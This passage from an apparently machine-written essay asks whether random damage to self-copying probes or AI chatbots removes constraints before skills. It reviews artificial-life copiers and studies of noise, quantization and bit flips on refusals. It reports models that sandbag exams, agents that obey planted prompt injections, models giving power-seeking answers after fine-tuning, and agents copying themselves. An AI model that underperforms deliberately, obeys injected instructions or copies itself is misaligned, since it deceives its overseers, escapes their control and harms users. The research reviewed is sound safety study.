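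Copiers can be short in the first language because it already has an instruction that copies a byte. Avida has instructions for reserving memory, copying an instruction and releasing an offspring, and all 914 of its shortest copiers use all three. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that in the grid-based models von Neumann and his successors studied, the rules are simple and general, and the constructor is part of the copier itself. Far more would therefore have to come together by chance for a copier to arise in those models.

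A probe that has lost its orders but still has a factory and a blueprint is more like a program in the first kind of system, because it needs only the order to start building. If 282 billion such probes sat idle with random orders, the chance that any of them had one particular 48-bit order to copy would be about one in 1,000. If an order to copy were as likely to arise by chance as a copier is in Knierim and colleagues' system, almost 10,000 of the probes would have one.

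Any of those probes could restart the expansion, and its descendants would inherit no aim except copying. This route to step (5) doesn't depend on premise (2). Chance might produce orders to mine or send reports as often as orders to copy, but only the probes that copied would multiply. The estimate is generous, though, because the factories would have to survive until cosmic rays had scrambled the orders.

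The code that does the copying can also spread without the rest of a program. Knierim and colleagues report that some copiers reproduce their working code and most of their bytes but leave some bytes of the program they overwrite in place. A probe with a fault like this could give its offspring a complete factory but only part of its value specification.

One case is closer to Anderson's prediction that every line would die out. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Coreworld, an older system in which copiers only two instructions long often took over. When Coreworld's creators added a more complex copier that already worked, its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct. A probe's copying machinery is much more complex than either of these copiers, so a probe would need far more accurate copying to survive.

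### Useless code that keeps growing

Genetic programming, a method for breeding programs to solve a given problem, often makes programs longer instead of shorter. The computer scores a population of programs, favours the better ones as parents, and makes new programs by swapping pieces between them. After many generations, the programs often keep growing without scoring better, which programmers call bloat, and much of the added code has no effect.

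Selection can cause bloat even when it doesn't reward length. In 1997 William Langdon and Riccardo Poli compared runs with and without selection and found that selection caused the growth. They argued that many more long programs than short ones achieve a given score. Once improvements become rare, most of the successful new programs match their parents' scores, so the population drifts toward longer code.

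Another explanation is that useless code absorbs damage. Suppose a program has 20 essential instructions, and breeding changes one randomly chosen instruction in each offspring. If the program has no other instructions, every change hits an essential one. If it also has 180 useless instructions, only one change in ten does. But this protection depends on each offspring getting a fixed number of changes. Cosmic rays strike every bit at a given rate, so a longer program would take more hits, and its essential instructions would be just as exposed.

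Bloat is good evidence that selection and random change don't always shorten a program. It is weaker evidence against premise (2), because the extra code usually does nothing.

### No goals and no cap on copies

None of these programs represents a goal or plans toward one. An Avida program carries out its instructions, and the system gives it more processor time if it performs EQU correctly. If the researchers stopped the reward, the same program would keep performing EQU until errors broke it. These experiments are therefore evidence about probes that run a fixed copying routine, but they can't show what a planning probe would do with a damaged goal.

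They also don't test a cap on copies, but a modified version of Tierra could. An experimenter could give the ancestor a counter that stops its loop after two offspring, add a task that has no effect on copying, and record how long the counter and the task each survive. Running the experiment once with equal shares of processor time and once with shares proportional to program length would help separate the effect of losing the cap from the advantage of a shorter program.

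Knierim and colleagues used their test for self-copying mainly to find out when the first copier appeared. The test could also help measure the mutation bias if someone applied it to every one-byte variant of a known copier and counted how many could no longer copy themselves. If the original program also performed another task, a second test could show how many of the variants that still copied had lost that task and how many now did something else.

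## What random damage does to trained AI models

Developers train AI chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a weapon. These refusals are closer to a constraint than anything in a Tierra or Avida program. Researchers can damage a chatbot at random, count how often it still refuses, and test its skills with an exam. If it stops refusing but still scores as well on the exam, the damage has removed a constraint and spared the abilities, as premises (2) and (3) predict for a probe.

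A chatbot is a neural network, a program that turns input into output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights together in small steps until the output improves. The model's aims, limits and skills all depend on the same weights, so no part of memory corresponds to the fourth line of the probe's scoring formula. Only a test can show whether damage removes the aims, the limits or the skills first.

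The ability to refuse isn't spread perfectly evenly across a model's weights, however. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes moving selected weights from a model trained to refuse into a version without that training. The ability to refuse came mostly from weights in the middle layers, and more from those that process each word separately than from those that relate words to one another. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites work in which researchers held weights that refusals depended on fixed during further training, and the model still became less safe.

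### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed all the weights of four chatbots at once. They moved the weights in steps along a random direction, which sets how much each weight rises or falls relative to the others, by up to half the overall size of each layer's weights. At each step they made 80 harmful requests and counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure.

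Small changes left refusals almost intact, but beyond a certain distance refusals collapsed abruptly in all four models. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance the "safety basin". They also tested one of the models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on algebra, American history and foreign policy. Its scores declined gradually, though a little damage raised them in two of the subjects.

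Two of the sample replies show that the effect of a change depends heavily on its direction. After a change of 25 per cent one way, Llama 2 correctly added up a company's spending but began to answer a request for a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. After an equal change in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request but failed to do the sum. At 50 per cent either way, it produced gibberish. The first change removed the model's refusal but may not have made it dangerous, because its tutorial began by advising the reader to identify the needs of the person they wanted to help.

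The method counts gibberish as a failure because it contains no refusal phrase. However, Peng and colleagues found the same basin when a second AI model judged the replies, and Llama 2 stayed fluent until the change reached about 40 per cent. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar basin for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average safety score stayed at 0.9 or higher when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to its weights.

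A basin would delay the loss of a constraint in a line of probes, but not prevent it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that one large change can push a model out of the basin where many small ones might not. Independent random changes partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. If each round of copying shifted the weights by 1 per cent and the basin's edge lay at 25 per cent, a line would reach the edge after about 625 rounds, compared with 25 if every change pointed the same way.

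Another kind of added restraint failed more readily. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports tests on models that were either instructed to do badly on exams or trained to do well only when given a password. Random noise in the weights raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and exam, but it never helped when the password was supplied. The noise seems to have removed the restraint before it damaged the ability. Some of the gain may not be recovered ability, because a model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score below chance, and noise that made it guess would raise its score.

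### Do refusals fail before skills?

Much of the evidence comes from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software has to round. This changes nearly every weight. The rounding isn't random, but the people who do it are trying to save memory, not to change what the model refuses.

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared rounding with random noise in one model. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) rounded the weights of two smaller models, and *QuantiBias* (2026) reports on a larger one. The three papers used different exams and different harmful requests, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

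| Model | Damage | Exam score, per cent | Harmful requests answered, per cent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Weakest weight noise | 67.8 → 64.9 | 10.7 → 14.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Strongest weight noise | 67.8 → 59.9 | 10.7 → 16.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 4-bit weights | 67.8 → 65.3 | 10.7 → 21.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit weights | 71.6 → 67.3 | 14.7 → 19.0 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
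| Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit weights | 42.6 → 23.2 | 56.7 → 77.6 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B | About 1 bit per weight | 95.2 → 87.7 | About 2 throughout | *QuantiBias* |

In Llama-3-8B, the weakest noise and 4-bit rounding lowered exam scores by about the same amount, but rounding added more than twice as many harmful answers, so the random damage weakened refusals less. Under the strongest noise, the model lost 12 per cent of its exam score and 7 per cent of its refusals. A second AI judge put the loss of refusals at 15 per cent, so which of the two fell more depends on the judge.

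Qwen3-4B answered 13 more of 300 harmful requests after rounding. It also went along with more requests to deceive (54 per cent, up from 43), yet followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before. The 1.7-billion-weight model broke down. Its score on a programming test fell from 41 to 9 per cent, and 42 per cent of its replies to harmful requests became repetitive, up from 3 per cent. Much of its apparent loss of restraint was incoherence, as when it answered a request for an insult with a loop of sentences about "insinuating".

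Qwen3.6-27B lost some ability while its refusals held, the opposite of what premise (2) predicts. But refusing is only one of the habits that training gives a model, and *QuantiBias* also found more social bias in this model's open-ended writing at levels of rounding too mild to affect its exam scores.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) makes the strongest case that refusals fail first. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten combinations, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of the text stayed about the same or improved. The worst result came from a Llama model with one billion weights, stored by a common 4-bit method. Formats with five or more bits per weight changed refusals by less than three percentage points.

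"Quality" here mainly means how closely a reply resembles a reference text. On one such measure, the worst-hit Llama model scored eight points higher after the damage, which suggests that the measure tracks something other than skill. Kadadekar also examined the parts of the network that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests. These parts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other parts, but this did not predict which models would stop refusing.

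Pruning, which removes weights, is the closest match to the deletions in premise (2). *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares ways of pruning at a ratio of 30 per cent in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model refused more often when pruning spared structures important for refusing than when it was random, which fits the evidence that refusals are partly concentrated. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that aggressive pruning disproportionately harms ordinary performance. In 2024 Adib Hasan, Ileana Rugina and Alex Wang found that removing up to 20 per cent of the least important weights made chatbots better at refusing disguised harmful requests.

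Damage can also affect the running computation without changing the stored weights. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the signals passing between layers and raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27 per cent, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes the effects of rounding the numbers in a model's working memory of a conversation. Gemma-2-9B refused 73 per cent of harmful requests at first and 72 per cent with 3-bit memory, but only 13 per cent with 2-bit memory. Llama-3.1-8B refused more of them with 3-bit memory than it had originally. Like a fault in the working part of von Neumann's machine, this damage would not pass to a probe's offspring.

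### Small random changes go both ways

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of rounding from that of any other disturbance of the same size. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared the two in models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The tests used requests where refusal was uncertain, either because the request was disguised or because someone had already written the first few words of a compliant reply.

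Rounding reduced the share of disguised requests that Llama-3.2-3B answered from 45.0 per cent to 34.8, but raised the share of harmful replies that Qwen2.5-3B continued from 18.0 per cent to 24.2. A third model showed no clear change. Kaya then replaced the rounding errors in the first two models with random changes of the same size, six times for each model. The six versions of Llama ranged from 7.3 percentage points fewer harmful answers to 6.5 more. On average, the random changes made almost no difference in either model.

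Random damage strengthened refusals about as often as it weakened them, so premise (2) fails in this experiment. This should be expected from small changes, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. If a small change to the weights makes refusals slightly rarer, the exact opposite change makes them slightly more common, and random damage is equally likely to produce either. Reversing the sign of every rounding error did tend to reverse the effect, although neither reversed version on its own differed clearly from the original model.

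A bias toward loss can appear only if the damage is large enough for the curve to bend or the model starts near perfection. Before any damage, the four chatbots that Peng and colleagues tested answered at most 2.5 per cent of 520 plainly harmful requests, so they had little room to improve. A network is more like the cap stored as a number than the order written in English, because almost any set of weights produces some behaviour, and a small change usually alters a limit without destroying it.

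More refusals don't mean better judgement, since after rounding, Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests worded like the disguised ones. Kaya also tested just six random changes per model and measured ability only by how well each damaged model predicted the original's replies to harmless requests.

### Flipped bits

Noise and rounding change almost every weight slightly, whereas a cosmic ray may flip one or two bits in a single weight. Engineers call a random flip a "soft error" if it corrupts data without harming the device. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that soft errors can make a model generate false statements. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) finds that flips in the lowest bits of a number are almost harmless and flips in the highest two are the most disruptive.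 Computers store such numbers in a kind of scientific notation, and flipping the top bit of the exponent in a 32-bit number changes its size by a factor of 2^128.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, came closest to reproducing the cosmic ray in the opening example. They tested three models of 27 to 30 billion weights as agents that used tools to carry out tasks. In each of more than 4,300 runs, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and compared the results with those of more than 2,400 undamaged runs.

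Qwen3.6-27B controlled household devices correctly in 71.4 per cent of damaged runs and 75.6 per cent of undamaged ones. Some faults made a model repeat a single word or fragment until it reached its length limit. Rubey and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read. Among runs in which the agent still did its own task correctly, the damage barely changed how often it obeyed them. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate was 32.7 per cent before the damage and 32.5 per cent after.

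That average includes at least one fault like the lost cap. The researchers took a fault that had led an agent to obey a planted instruction and ran the damaged model on every task. It obeyed 43 per cent of planted instructions, up from 31 per cent without the fault, while its success at ordinary tasks went from 56 to 58 per cent. In tasks set in a workplace chat program, it obeyed 92 per cent of planted instructions, up from 57. Damage to one weight had weakened a constraint and left the model's skills intact. But the researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, and the unchanged average suggests that such faults are either rare or offset by others that make agents more resistant.

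They also gave the agents opportunities to do harm on their own initiative. Damage raised the share of harmful actions from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B but lowered it slightly in the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate such effects from ordinary variation between runs.

A probe controlled by a network of this size would need excellent error correction just to keep working. At one error per billion bits, a copy of 27 billion 16-bit weights contains about 430 flipped bits. If one flip in 100 stopped the probe from copying itself, a line of probes that doubles every generation could survive only about 69 flips per copy, so at 430 it would die out. Error correction strong enough to preserve the probe's skills would also protect its constraints, because both depend on the same weights.

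### Changes that come from training

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It also changes the weights, but each example pushes them toward a particular behaviour rather than in a random direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, on average only about one 84,000th (one over the square root of 7 billion) of a random change's length lies along any given direction. A small change from training can therefore affect behaviour as much as an enormous random one.

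In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chatbot even on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. They fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama 2 then answered about 16 per cent of harmful requests, up from less than 1 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 32 per cent, up from 6. In 2024 Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson found that some harmless examples weakened refusals much more than others, especially those written as lists or mathematics.

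The skills survived because the examples used them, but none of the examples involved refusing. Selection similarly preserves a function that affects copying and lets an unused one decay. But this gives premise (2) little support, because consistent pressure to be helpful, not random damage, caused the loss of refusals.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious or power-seeking answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone can't explain it.

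Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It looks more like a change in the model's disposition than a loss of its constraints, because the model still refused most direct requests for harmful help. A model that had only lost its constraints would have answered those requests and otherwise behaved as before. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI traced the effect partly to a pattern of internal activity that was also strong when models read the words of morally questionable characters. They restored normal behaviour by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

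This is the best evidence from AI models for Benford's view that a damaged machine may acquire new motives. The model had already learned from human writing how a villain talks, so fine-tuning didn't have to build the new disposition from nothing. Neither did the flip from "avoid" to "approach". But training caused the change, as it did with the researchers' sign-flip bug. The 6,000 examples all pushed the weights the same way, and no one has shown that random damage often pushes them in such a direction. A probe that kept learning during its flight might therefore be more likely to acquire new motives from its experiences than from cosmic ray damage.

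### Refusing less is not copying more

When a chatbot stops refusing, it answers more requests, but it keeps the other habits its makers trained into it and gains no drive to copy itself, so it hasn't become a bare replicator. Like the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes, its weights can be copied only with equipment that someone else supplies.

None of these damage experiments reported a drive to copy, but they measured refusals, exam scores and particular harmful acts, not attempts at self-copying, so they are weak evidence that no such drive appeared. Self-copying has been tested in undamaged models. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University instructed two AI agents to copy themselves onto a computer, and one succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. Repeating the test with damaged weights and no instruction to copy would show whether damage alone ever leads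 a model to try, while repeating it with the instruction would show how much damage the ability to copy can survive.

The ability to copy might not last long. Suppose copying takes 50 steps, and an undamaged model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It succeeds in about 61 per cent of attempts. If damage lowers its reliability to 97 per cent per step, it succeeds in only about 22 per cent. A loss too small to matter much in an exam could therefore make most copying attempts fail. Premise (3) would be hard to defend if the probe's network had to plan and supervise every step, but not if a fixed routine outside the network did the copying.
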